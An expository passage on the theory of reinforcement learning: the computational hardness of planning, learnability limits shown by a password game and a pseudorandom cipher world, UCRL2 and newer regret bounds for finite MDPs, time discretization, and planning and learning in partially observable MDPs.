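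Planning can be hard even when each step of the world is easy to compute. In one game against chance, the world displays a logical formula with 100 variables. The agent sets the first variable to true or false, a coin sets the second, the agent sets the third, and so on. At the end, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the formula is true. The agent sees the whole state, which consists of the formula and the values chosen so far. But a good choice may depend on the earlier tosses, so a complete plan has to cover 2⁵⁰ possible sequences of tosses. Deciding whether some policy wins such a game with a probability above 1/2 is PSPACE-complete.

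Asking for an approximate answer doesn't make this easier. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) uses a theorem of Adi Shamir's to turn any problem in PSPACE into a game of this kind. The best policy wins either more than 99.9% of the time or less than 0.1%, depending on the answer to the original problem, so an agent that could estimate its best chance of winning to within 0.4 could solve that problem. The paper uses these games to prove results about partially observed worlds, but the games themselves are fully observed and have short transition rules, so the conclusion holds here too.

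The exact complexity of planning depends on how many steps a plan may take. *Probabilistic Propositional Planning* (Littman, 1997) studies the problem of deciding, from a short description of a world, whether some plan reaches a goal with sufficient probability. This problem is EXP-complete in general and PSPACE-complete if plans may take only polynomially many steps. Littman and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state, the plan can be as large as necessary, and the probabilities have at most polynomially many digits. Liberatore describes worlds with circuits of logic gates, and polynomial-size circuits can encode every polynomial-time rule exactly. *Encyclopaedia of Complexity Results for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Process Problems* (Mundhenk, Goldsmith and colleagues, 1997) shows more generally that the difficulty ranges from very easy to provably intractable, depending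 on how the process is represented and which policies the agent may use.

Two of these conditions limit how far the results apply to the agents described so far. Littman and colleagues note that converting the goal problem to a discounted-reward problem can require a discount factor exponentially close to 1. If γ is 1 − 2⁻³⁰, the effective horizon is several billion steps. With γ fixed at 0.99, an agent can plan by drawing a limited number of random futures from a simulator. Kearns, Mansour and Ng showed in 1999 that this method gives nearly optimal actions, and that its running time doesn't depend on the number of states but grows exponentially with the effective horizon. For a horizon of 459 steps and two actions, it would take more than 2⁴⁵⁹ simulations.

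The second condition is the size of the rewards. Lusena and colleagues prove that finding a policy whose value is within any fixed distance of the best is EXP-hard for worlds with short descriptions. Their proof uses rewards so large that writing one down takes exponentially many digits. Rescaling them to lie between 0 and 1 would make the permitted error extremely small, so the theorem doesn't rule out rough planning over long horizons.

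An agent might be unable to store an optimal policy even if someone else gave it one. Liberatore proves that some worlds with short descriptions have no optimal policy that fits into a polynomial-size circuit, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The hierarchy is a sequence of complexity classes above NP that most computer scientists believe are all different. The hardness of planning alone would not imply this result, because a very hard question can have a short answer. For example, a single bit is enough to record whether a given program stops.

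These are all worst-case results. They imply that no fast method plans well in every world of the class (the PSPACE results assume that PSPACE differs from P). The switch panel also has a short description and a huge table, yet planning for a known goal there takes very little computation. The theorems don't establish how common the hard worlds are among those an agent would meet.

### A password and a cipher

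An agent can also fail in worlds where planning is trivial, because it can't find out which world it is in. It may have too little experience to tell, or too little computing time.

Kosoy's password game is an example of the first. The agent types binary digits into a terminal. After 21 digits, the terminal unlocks if they match the password. Otherwise it goes blank and the agent has to start again. The agent earns a reward of 1 for every step on which it leaves the terminal unlocked. An agent that knows the password can type it in and wait, but one that doesn't can only try passwords one after another. If all passwords are equally likely, this takes about a million attempts on average, or 22 million steps. More computing power doesn't help, because each failed attempt rules out only one password.

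By most measures this is a small and friendly world. Its description consists of a few lines of program and 21 bits. It has no traps, and its diameter is only 41 steps, because an agent that has just typed a wrong first digit needs 20 more to clear the terminal and 21 to enter the password. One might hope for a regret bound in these quantities, such as

regret up to time T ≤ constant × K^α × D^β × T^δ

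where K is the length of the world's description, D is its diameter, and α, β and δ are constants with δ below 1. Kosoy points out that the password game rules this out. With a password of m digits, K and D grow only in proportion to m. After T = 2^(m−1) steps, the agent has tried fewer than 1 in 2m of the possible passwords, so its regret is still close to T. The bound would then require T^(1−δ) to be at most some polynomial in m, which is false for large m because T is exponential in m.

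The bound is arguably too strict, since no agent could have guessed the password. Kosoy agrees, and suggests treating patternless information as chance, so that not knowing it doesn't add to an agent's regret. Part of the difficulty is deciding in general which information is patternless. Treating information as chance also changes what counts as regret, as it did when a coin decided between the two buttons.

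A second world gives the agent plenty of information, but in a form it can't use. This world uses a pseudorandom function F, which takes a secret key and a number and returns a single bit. F is public and runs in polynomial time. Without the key, no polynomial-time procedure can tell F's outputs from coin tosses. At step t the agent sees the number t, guesses 0 or 1, and receives a reward of 1 if the guess equals F(key, t). Whether the guess is right or wrong, the agent can work out the correct bit from the reward. There are no traps, and an agent that knows the key earns 1 at every step.

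With unlimited computation, the agent learns this world quickly. It keeps a list of all keys that fit the history and guesses the bit that most of them give. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the list, so with an n-bit key the agent makes at most n mistakes. With a 128-bit key, it loses at most 128 units of reward however long it plays, but its list starts with about 3 × 10³⁸ keys.

No agent that runs in polynomial time can do noticeably better than guessing. Suppose some agent were right 60% of the time over the first n² steps. On real coin tosses, it would be right about half the time. We could then tell F from coin tosses by the agent's score, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function. The agent's regret is therefore about T/2 for any number of steps T that is polynomial in n. The claim is about what happens as keys get longer, since for any one key length an agent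 could eventually try every key.

Cryptographers can construct such functions from any one-way function, meaning one that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P differs from NP. But much of modern cryptography depends on them, and a theory that needs fast agents to learn every world with fast laws would have to assume that they don't exist.

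This argument also applies to the speed priors. A short program writes the sequence of bits F(key, 1), F(key, 2) and so on in polynomial time, so the theorem of Filan and colleagues applies and the predictor makes few errors. They also show that on such a sequence, a computer can make the predictions of Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time. But that time is polynomial in the length of the sequence for a fixed program. Their bound contains a factor of 2 to the power of twice the program's length, which for a 128-bit key is at least 2²⁵⁶. Vovk's predictor is fast because it considers only programs whose length is logarithmic in the length of the sequence, so it can't take such a key into account until the sequence is exponentially long in the key's length.

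### Computable but intractable

Kosoy objects that adding time limits to Solomonoff's prior typically produces agents that are computable but still intractable. The speed priors and AIXItl are examples. Kosoy suspects that the limits fail because they have nothing to do with how a program is built from its parts. A bound on running time ensures that the agent can simulate a world, but gives it no way to break the world into pieces it could plan for separately. A time limit also makes simplicity hard to measure. Yanyi Liu and Rafael Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if it is hard to calculate the length of the shortest program that writes a typical string within a polynomial time limit.

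The objection seems right if the class is meant as a set of worlds in which a feasible agent should succeed. The class includes the two buttons and the world built to defeat any given polynomial-time policy, so it keeps the difficulties of the computable environments and adds new ones about running time. It is more defensible as a description of where agents live. If the state can grow, the class contains worlds larger than any given agent. Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent inside such a world, as a finite part of the state that the world's own rule updates, and prove that the rest of the world is then, for the agent, a POMDP with infinitely many states. Hardly any other class allows for an agent that runs on the same rule as its surroundings.

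Polynomial time also remains a reasonable requirement for each hypothesis that an agent considers. As Kosoy notes, an agent can come close to Bayes-optimality in feasible time only if it can find a good policy for each hypothesis in its prior, and this usually means it can also simulate each one. Fast laws are therefore close to necessary, but the formula game and the cipher show that they are far from sufficient. Kosoy proposes replacing general programs with languages designed for efficient planning, in which a world that is short to describe is also easy to plan for.

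## What does restricting the theory to finite Markov decision processes buy?

If a world is small enough to write out as a table, an agent can plan in it and learn it in time polynomial in the number of states. Theorists can also prove regret bounds that apply after a finite number of steps, and lower bounds that limit how much better any algorithm could do. No results this strong hold for all computable environments or for all worlds with polynomial-time laws. But the guarantees for finite Markov decision processes weaken as the table grows, and most interesting worlds have enormous tables.

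### Planning by value iteration

Let V(s) be the most discounted reward an agent can expect from state s, this time without rescaling the weights. An action a brings the reward r(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and from there the agent can expect V(s′). The best values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

This equation has the same form as AIXI's formula, with the state in place of the history. Histories keep getting longer, but a finite MDP has a fixed number S of states, so writing the equation for each state gives S equations with S unknowns.

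Value iteration solves them by repeated substitution. It starts with V = 0 everywhere, calculates the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new V, and repeats. In the switch world with n = 3 there are 8 states and 4 actions. By symmetry, a state's value depends only on how many switches are wrong. With γ = 0.9, the rounds go as follows:

| Round | 0 wrong | 1 wrong | 2 wrong | 3 wrong |
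|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.71 | 1.71 | 0.81 |
| limit | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8.1 |

The goal's reward affects settings one flip further away in each round. By round 3, the maximizing action is correct in every state, although the values are still far from their limits. Each round reduces the largest error by at least a tenth, so after 66 rounds every value is within 0.01 of its limit.

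One round takes at most about S²A operations, where A is the number of actions, because each of the SA rows can list up to S next states. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ). On the panel, each row has a single next state, so a round takes 32 lookups for n = 3 and 33 billion for n = 30. The larger panel needs 30 rounds before the setting opposite the goal gets a positive value. Those rounds take about a trillion lookups in total, which a computer can manage, but a panel with 100 switches would require too many.

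### Learning the table with UCRL2

An agent that doesn't know the table has to estimate it while acting. The standard algorithm for this is UCRL2, which *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) presents for worlds with a finite diameter D. Moitra credits an earlier algorithm by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh with the first finite-sample guarantee of this kind. That algorithm already had polynomial limits on running time and experience, but its guarantee implies regret of order T^(2/3) at best, which UCRL2 reduces to about √T.

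UCRL2 knows only the number of states and actions at the start. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and estimates each row's average reward and transition probabilities from what followed. Around these estimates it draws confidence sets. After N tries of an action, a row of transition probabilities is plausible at step t if its entries differ from the estimates by a total of at most

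√(14 · S · log(2At/δ) / N)

and there is a similar limit for rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true table is plausible at every step.

The algorithm then finds the plausible table that allows the highest long-run average reward and follows the best policy for that table. This is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. If the table is accurate, the agent collects a lot of reward. Otherwise, it gathers data on the inaccurate rows it relied on, and those rows soon stop being plausible. On the switch panel, an untried flip might lead to a setting that gives a reward of 1 forever, so the agent tries that flip.

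The algorithm doesn't have to search through the infinitely many plausible tables. In each round of value iteration, it adjusts each row by moving as much probability as the confidence set allows from the states with the lowest current values to the state with the highest. If the estimated probabilities of three states, listed from highest to lowest value, are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the permitted total difference is 0.2, the adjusted row is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A round still takes on the order of S²A operations.

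UCRL2 replans only at the start of each episode. An episode ends when the agent has tried some action in some state as often during the episode as in all earlier episodes together. For n = 3, this allows at most about 570 episodes in a million steps, but a bad policy may stay in use for a long time. *Logarithmic regret of exploration in average reward Markov decision processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) proposes a different rule for ending episodes. Under this rule, the loss during bad episodes grows logarithmically instead of linearly, and the total regret is no worse.

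### Why regret depends on the diameter

Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, for any starting state and any T > 1, UCRL2's regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ))

They measure regret against T times the best long-run average reward, which differs from the best policy's expected total reward over T steps by at most a constant times D.

The diameter D matters because it limits how much reward the agent can lose through a wrong estimate. Suppose the total reward expected from state x were more than D above that expected from state y. An agent in y could reach x in at most D steps on average, missing at most D units of reward on the way, so y would be worth more than assumed. The optimistic values of any two states therefore differ by at most D. If the probabilities in a row are off by a total of ε, the agent misjudges the expected value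 of the next state by at most εD/2.

After N tries of a row, ε is on the order of √(S/N). Summing 1/√N over n tries of one row gives about 2√n. When SA rows share T tries, the total is at most about 2√(SAT). Multiplying by D√S gives a bound of order D·S·√(AT).

No algorithm can do much better on every MDP. Jaksch and colleagues show that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 0.015·√(DSAT) after T steps in some MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 · log S / log A, and T is at least DSA. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) raises the constant to 0.02 for moderately large MDPs, and to 0.0291 under stricter conditions.

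In the worlds used in their proof, pairs of states form a tree, and in each pair one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. From the state with reward 1, every action returns the agent to the other state with a small probability. From the state with reward 0, three actions move the agent around the tree. The rest lead to the state with reward 1 with the same small probability, except that somewhere in the tree one action does so slightly more often. To find that action, the agent has to try nearly all the actions that can lead to reward many times.

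The switch panel doesn't satisfy the conditions of the 2010 lower bound. With 3 switches it has too few states and actions, and with 30 switches the bound requires a diameter of at least 121, while the panel's is 30. The lower bound also uses a different worst-case world for each T. In any single world, regret can eventually grow much more slowly. Jaksch and colleagues prove that UCRL2's expected regret grows no faster than log T divided by the gap between the best and second-best long-run average rewards, up to factors that don't depend on T. On the panel this gap is 1/2, because the second-best policy keeps leaving the goal and coming back.

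### Tighter bounds since 2010

The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of about √(DS), ignoring constants and logarithms. Later research closed this gap and replaced the diameter D with the span H, which is the largest difference that the starting state can make to an optimal agent's long-run total reward. The span is never larger than D and can be far smaller. If two equally good rooms are a million steps apart, the diameter is at least a million, but the span may be close to zero because the agent does as well starting in one room as in the other. On the panel with three switches, D = 3, while H = 2 because an agent that starts with every switch wrong misses two rewards.

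Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, and Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*, compare the main algorithms. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret for large T is:

| Algorithm | Regret | Computable in polynomial time? | Must know H in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | D·S·√(AT) | yes | no |
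| REGAL | H·S·√(AT) | no | yes |
| SCAL | H·S·√(AT) | yes | yes |
| EBF | √(HSAT) | no | yes |
| PMEVI-DT | √(HSAT) | yes | no |
| FOCUS | √(HSAT) | yes | no |

EBF reached the best possible order in 2019, but it relies on an oracle to solve difficult optimisation problems. PMEVI-DT, by Boone and Zhang, was the first algorithm to reach it with a feasible amount of computation. It uses the data to narrow down how much better one state can be than another, and excludes optimistic tables that contradict the result.

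An optimal rate for large T can still be useless in practice. PMEVI-DT's bound reaches the optimal order only after about H¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ steps, which is about 10⁵¹ for a panel of three switches. FOCUS, the algorithm of Zamir and colleagues, reaches it after about H²S³A steps, which is 8,192 for the same panel, ignoring constants and logarithms. They also prove that no algorithm without knowledge of H can have a regret bound whose fixed initial term is smaller than about H²SA. An algorithm that knows H can reduce that term's dependence on H from quadratic to linear.

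The main alternative to optimism is posterior (Thompson) sampling, which draws a new table at the start of each episode. Planning is simpler because ordinary value iteration on that one table is enough. The guarantees are usually weaker, because most bound only the average regret over tables drawn from the agent's prior, and regret on a particular table could be much higher. Boone and Zhang cite one exception from 2023, which combined posterior sampling with optimism to get a bound that holds with high probability for each table.

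Theorists know even more about the case in which the agent can use a simulator to sample any row. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, analyse the simplest method, which draws equally many samples from each row and plans in the estimated table. To get within ε of the best long-run average with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs on the order of SAD·log(SA/δ)/ε² samples. No method that fixes the number of samples per row in advance can do better by more than a constant factor. The table has S²A entries, but for a given diameter the number of samples grows only in proportion to SA, up to the logarithm, so an estimated table can be wrong in many entries and still be good enough for choosing a policy.

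### The cost of size

The total regret after T steps can't exceed T, so a regret bound is informative only when it is below T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, UCRL2's bound is below T when T exceeds D²S²A. With three switches, that is 9 × 64 × 4, or about 2,300 steps. With 30 switches, it is about 3 × 10²² steps, which would take a million years at a billion steps per second.

With the constants included, the bound is even weaker. For three switches and δ = 0.1, it falls below T only after about 54 million steps. This is partly because the proof uses conservative estimates, but the algorithm also uses wide confidence sets. The entries of two rows can differ by at most 2 in total, and on this panel the confidence set allows that full difference until the agent has tried an action in a state about 390 times. Before then, the data on where the action leads do not exclude any possible row.

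These figures describe UCRL2's guarantee. A learner that was told how the switches work and had only to find the goal would need far less experience, because it could visit each setting once by flipping one switch at a time. That would take at most 8 steps for n = 3 and about 537 million on average for n = 30. UCRL2 cannot use the fact that switch 5 does the same thing in every setting. It treats each row of the table as a separate fact, so on the large panel it has to learn what switch 5 does in each of about a billion settings.

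Even knowing less than this can help a lot. If the agent knows H, the regret of FOCUS in deterministic worlds is on the order of HSA and grows only logarithmically with T. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the rewards, so it fits a panel whose goal the agent knows but whose wiring it doesn't. For 30 switches, HSA is about 10¹², which is about thirty billion times smaller than the figure for UCRL2 but still grows with the size of the table.

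### Worlds that don't fit

The regret bounds depend on five assumptions about the world, and ordinary situations violate each of them. The agent must observe the state, which it can't do if a cover hides the panel and it sees only its rewards. The number of states must be finite, but a robot arm's angle can be any real number. The world must have no traps, which excludes the two buttons. The world's rules must stay the same, and time must pass in discrete steps.

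Zamir and colleagues also avoid the assumption about traps by proving bounds for a different standard, γ-regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best discounted value available from its current state. The optimal order is √(SAT/(1 − γ)), even in worlds with traps. But like asymptotic optimality, γ-regret doesn't count damage already done.

If a technician rewires the panel now and then, the old counts become misleading. Jaksch and colleagues handle this by restarting UCRL2 at lengthening intervals. If the agent knows in advance that the rules will stay fixed within each of ℓ periods, its regret is at most of order ℓ^(1/3)·T^(2/3)·D·S·√A, up to logarithms. This is sublinear as long as the number of changes doesn't grow with T. If the technician comes every 1,000 steps, ℓ is T/1,000, so the bound is proportional to T and gives no guarantee. If an opponent sets the rewards in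 response to what the agent has done, as the world built against a particular policy does, the agent's loss can grow in proportion to T.

A theorist could try to avoid most of these problems by treating the whole history as the state, but the regret bound would then guarantee nothing. This choice turns any environment into an MDP with unlimited states, and the Bellman equation still holds. Moitra writes it in this form for partially observed worlds. On the panel with three switches, however, there are 4^t possible histories after t steps, or about a million after ten. A table for T steps therefore has S of at least 4^T, which makes D·S·√(AT) larger than T for every T. Since no history recurs, the diameter is infinite, each count N stays at 0 or 1, and the confidence sets never shrink.

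### Cutting time into steps

Physical processes usually run continuously, and the steps in an MDP come from how often the agent observes and acts. *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization* (Tallec, Blier and Ollivier, 2019) describes a world whose state changes at a rate F(s, a). An agent that checks the state every Δ seconds, and holds its action in between, faces an ordinary MDP. The next state is the one the world reaches after Δ seconds under that action.

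The reward and the discount have to change with the step length. If r is the reward per second, γ is the discount factor per second and each step lasts Δ seconds, then each step should give a reward of r·Δ and have a discount factor of γ^Δ. With γ = 0.9, the factor per step is about 0.990 at 10 steps per second and 0.998 at 50. If a designer keeps the factor at 0.9 per step, the agent looks about ten steps ahead, which is one second at 10 steps per second but only a fifth of a second at 50.

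With this scaling, the value of a fixed policy approaches its continuous-time value as Δ shrinks, at least if the world is smooth enough. But some regret bounds get worse. Halving Δ doubles both the number of steps in an hour and the diameter in steps, and halves the reward per step. For a fixed number of states, UCRL2's bound on the reward lost per hour then grows by a factor of √2, even though an agent that can react faster should do at least as well. The optimal order √(DSAT) doesn't change, because its two factors of √2 cancel the halving of the rewards, so the growth comes from the looseness of UCRL2's bound.

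Sampling alone doesn't produce a finite table if the state is a real number. Suppose a trolley moves at 1 cm per second along a track divided into 10 cm cells. Sampled once a second, it stays in its cell nine times out of ten. A table would record a 10% chance of leaving at each step, so the trolley could leave under this model after 1 second or after 30. But it always takes 10 seconds to cross a cell, so the cell and the action don't determine the probabilities of what happens next.

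A semi-Markov decision process can describe the trolley correctly. In this model, each action leads to a next state and a waiting time, which can have any distribution, and the discount depends on the length of the wait. The agent must then measure its average reward per unit of time. A job that yields a reward of 3 and takes ten minutes is better per decision than one that yields 1 and takes two minutes, but the short job yields 0.5 per minute and the long one only 0.3.

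In a continuous-time MDP, the waiting times are memoryless, meaning that the time already spent in a state doesn't affect how much longer the world stays there. So if there are finitely many states, discrete time loses nothing. Suppose a working machine breaks down once every ten hours on average, and a repair takes one hour on average. We can imagine a clock that ticks at random, once an hour on average. At each tick, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1 and a broken one starts working again. This gives an ordinary MDP with the same behaviour, so value iteration and the other methods apply.

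Some learning methods fail as the steps get shorter, even though the world itself remains well behaved. Q-learning estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a for one step and acting well afterwards, and chooses the action with the highest estimate. Tallec and colleagues prove that, for smooth deterministic worlds, Q(s, a) differs from the value of the state by an amount proportional to the step length Δ. In the limit, Q is the same for every action and can't be used to choose between them. If one action earns 1 more per second than another, their Q values differ by about 0.1 when a step lasts a tenth of a second, but by only about 0.001 when it lasts a millisecond. An estimate with an error of 0.02 is accurate enough to tell the actions apart in the first case but not in the second.

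Leemon Baird noticed this problem in 1994 and proposed learning a different quantity, the advantage divided by the step length:

(Q(s, a) − V(s)) / Δ

The rescaled advantage has a limit that still depends on the action. Tallec and colleagues adapt the idea to neural networks by training them to learn V and the rescaled advantage separately. They also change how the agent explores, because the effects of independent random actions nearly cancel out at very short intervals. For continuous actions, they use random disturbances that persist from one step to the next. In their experiments, the performance of two standard methods based on Q-learning collapsed when the steps became short, while the modified algorithm performed similarly over a wide range of step lengths. Yanwei Jia and Xun Yu Zhou have since developed a theory of continuous-time learning around the same rescaled quantity, which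 also covers worlds with noise.

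## What if the agent sees only part of the state?

If the agent can't see the state, a finite transition table no longer guarantees that it can plan or learn in a reasonable time. Such a world is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has the transition table of an MDP and a second table that gives the probability K(o | s) of each observation o in each state s. The agent sees only o and has to infer s from the history.

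### Beliefs in place of states

Take a single switch with a lamp that reports its position correctly 80% of the time. Flips always work, and rewards arrive only at the end, so they reveal nothing along the way. At first the agent considers "on" and "off" equally likely. If the lamp reads "on", the probability that the switch is on rises to 0.8. If the agent waits and the lamp reads "on" again, the probability becomes

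(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

The agent now flips the switch, which lowers the probability to 0.06. If the lamp still reads "on", the probability rises only to 0.2.

These probabilities are the agent's belief state, which is its distribution over the hidden states given the history. After action a and observation o, a belief b becomes

b′(s′) = K(o | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / N

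where the sum runs over the old states s, and N makes the new probabilities add up to 1. As Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, note, the belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so some optimal policy depends on the belief alone.

A POMDP is therefore an MDP whose states are beliefs, and the Bellman equation applies to it. But the agent can hold infinitely many beliefs about even the single switch. Each reading multiplies or divides the odds of "on" by 4, and a flip inverts them, so the odds can be any power of 4. Rounding the beliefs to a grid works only for small worlds. If every probability is a multiple of 0.1, a panel of three switches allows 19,448 beliefs and a panel of six allows about 600 billion.

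Planning over beliefs includes deciding when to gather information. Suppose the agent can stop at any time and name the switch's position, for a reward of 1 if it is right. After one reading, it is right 80% of the time. A second reading either confirms the first or leaves the odds even, so it helps only if the agent is prepared to take a third, which can break the tie. An agent that takes three readings is right about 90% of the time.

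### The cost of hidden states

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finite-horizon planning is PSPACE-complete for POMDPs given as tables, provided the horizon is at most polynomial in the table's size. The same problem takes polynomial time when the agent sees the full state. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) notes that for rewards between 0 and 1, the 1987 proof shows only that extremely accurate approximation is hard. Later proofs, including one by Lusena and colleagues that uses formula games, showed that approximation to within a constant error is also hard.

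Hiding the state can make planning hard. For example, a judge secretly picks one clause of a logical formula, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₅". The agent sets the variables one at a time, without any observations, and receives a reward of 1 at the end if the chosen clause is true. With 100 variables and 400 clauses, about 80,000 states are enough to record the clause, the number of variables set so far, and whether the clause is already true. An agent that saw the clause could easily satisfy it, but one that doesn't see it can be sure of the reward only if it finds an assignment that makes all 400 clauses true. No known method does this quickly for every formula.

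Even if the agent is restricted to policies that react only to the current observation, finding the best one is NP-hard, and it may perform far worse than the best policy overall. Golowich and colleagues prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, some POMDPs have no nearly optimal policy with a short description.

Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that the problem is undecidable over an infinite horizon. No algorithm can determine, for every finite POMDP and every threshold, whether some policy's discounted value reaches the threshold. A finite table can produce infinitely many beliefs because the history has no length limit. The theorem depends on the threshold being exact, and a nearly optimal policy is still computable with discounting, as it is in any known computable environment.

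Learning can be impossible in practice even where planning is trivial. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) describes a combination lock with two hidden states, good and bad. The agent starts in the good state. Each step has one correct action, and any other action moves the agent to the bad state for the rest of the episode. Both states look the same until the last step, when the agent receives a reward of 1 if it is still in the good state. The world then restarts.

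An agent that knows the combination enters it. Any other agent has to try combinations one by one, so with A actions and H steps it needs a number of episodes exponential in H. With 2 actions and 30 choices, there are about a billion combinations. The password game also required exponentially many attempts, but its table of visible states was exponentially large too, so it didn't contradict the polynomial bounds for finite MDPs. The lock needs only two states at each step, so when the state is hidden, the experience needed can be exponential in the size of the table.

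### Observations that carry enough information

The judge and the lock are hard because the agent learns nothing about the state until it is too late. One remedy is to admit only worlds whose observations are informative. A POMDP is observable with constant κ > 0 if, at every step and for any two beliefs b and b′,

Σ |K(o | b) − K(o | b′)| ≥ κ · Σ |b(s) − b′(s)|

where K(o | b) is the probability of observation o under belief b. Beliefs that are far apart must lead to noticeably different observations. For the switch with the 80% lamp, κ is 0.6. For a lamp that is right half the time, it is 0. The condition places no restriction on the transition rule, which a designer often can't change, whereas adding better sensors may be possible.

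Golowich and colleagues prove that an algorithm can find a policy within ε of the best in time

H · (OA)^(C · log(SH/ε) / κ⁴)

where S, A and O are the numbers of states, actions and observations, H is the horizon, and C is a constant. For a fixed κ this is quasipolynomial, which means that the exponent grows only logarithmically. If K stands for the size of the problem and equals 1,000, a quasipolynomial such as K^(log₂ K) is about 10³⁰, while 2^K is about 10³⁰¹.

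The algorithm works because the agent's starting belief matters less as informative observations accumulate. Suppose one agent starts with a 50% belief that the switch is on and another with 90%. If neither flips the switch and "off" readings outnumber "on" readings by five, their beliefs fall to 0.1% and 0.9%. In general, the expected gap between a correct belief and one that started out uniform is at most about S(1 − κ⁴)^t after t steps. The agent can therefore keep only its most recent actions and observations, treat each possible recent sequence as a state, and plan in the resulting MDP. For the single switch, the bound falls below 0.01 after 39 steps. With two actions and two readings, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences of that length, so the guarantee is impractical even for this example.

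The condition is also stricter than it looks. Suppose each of n switches has its own lamp that is right 80% of the time. Compare the belief that an even number of switches are on, with all such settings equally likely, with the same belief for an odd number. The lamps' errors nearly hide this difference, so κ is only 0.6ⁿ. For three switches it is 0.216, which makes 1/κ⁴ about 459. For 30 switches it is about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Yet any two individual settings are easy to tell apart, because at least one lamp behaves differently. Golowich and colleagues show that requiring only pairs of states to look different isn't enough. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that satisfiability takes exponential time, planning also takes exponential time in some worlds that meet this weaker condition. Under the same hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm can plan in all observable POMDPs, even for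 a constant κ.

Similar conditions make learning possible. Liu and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if the smallest singular value of its observation table is at least α. This is roughly the observability condition with Euclidean distance in place of the sums above. The panel with n lamps again has α = 0.6ⁿ. Block MDPs, in which a single observation always identifies the state, are also weakly revealing.

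Their algorithm keeps every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It picks the model whose best policy has the highest expected reward, follows that policy for an episode, and updates the set. With high probability, its regret after k episodes is at most √k times a polynomial in S, A, O, H, 1/α and the logarithm of k. Some polynomial dependence on 1/α is unavoidable. If a single observation reveals too little, the condition can apply to m consecutive observations instead. This allows more states than observations, but the number of episodes needed can then grow exponentially with m.

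This bound covers only the amount of experience. Choosing the most promising model involves planning in POMDPs, and a direct implementation takes exponential time. The other 2022 paper by Golowich and colleagues gives an algorithm that learns observable POMDPs with quasipolynomial time and experience. The algorithm can't check which hidden states it has visited, so it looks for a small set of policies whose observation probabilities can be combined to reproduce those of every other policy. Together, these policies explore all the states the agent can realistically reach.

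Both learning results assume that the world restarts after H steps. An agent that falls into a trap loses at most the rest of one episode, so the results don't cover an agent whose world never restarts.

### Guessing the state

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) shows that planning requires less from the observations. It calls a POMDP ρ-decodable if some rule, possibly random, guesses the state correctly from the current observation with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. For n switches with 80% lamps, the best rule is to assume every lamp is correct, which gives ρ = 0.8ⁿ. For three switches, 1/ρ is about 2, while 1/κ⁴ is about 459.

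Every observable POMDP is decodable, with ρ at least κ²/9, but some decodable POMDPs are not observable. If a cover hides one switch on a panel and the others are visible, two states that differ only in the hidden switch look the same, so κ is 0. A coin toss still guesses the hidden switch correctly half the time, so ρ is 1/2. A computer can find the best ρ in polynomial time, while computing κ is NP-hard.

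For a fixed ρ, Dobson and colleagues can find a nearly optimal policy in quasipolynomial time. Their algorithm treats each guess as having a ρ/2 chance of being a revelation, a guess that is certain to be right. The agent can't tell which guesses were revelations, but if ρ is 1/2, the chance of none in 40 steps is about 1 in 100,000. The algorithm keeps the last L actions, observations and guesses, and the probability that the latest revelation came 0, 1, 2 or more steps ago. For each possibility, the recent record determines the belief. Unlike the earlier method, the new algorithm doesn't require the agent's starting belief to become irrelevant. It isn't always faster, since the earlier method handles long horizons better when the world is observable.

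The result is about planning in a known world, and decodability doesn't make an unknown world learnable. The combination lock has two states at each step, so a coin toss guesses the state correctly half the time, which makes the lock 1/2-decodable. Learning its combination still takes exponentially many episodes.

### When the history determines the state

Another restriction allows the state to be hidden but requires that an agent with the right model can always infer it from the history. In a regular decision process, a finite automaton reads the history one observation at a time and updates its state by a fixed rule. The automaton's state determines the probabilities of the next observation and reward for each action. Kosoy proposed nearly the same class, called unifilar MDPs, in which the automaton also reads the agent's actions. The two definitions agree if each observation shows the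 last action, as it does in the examples below.

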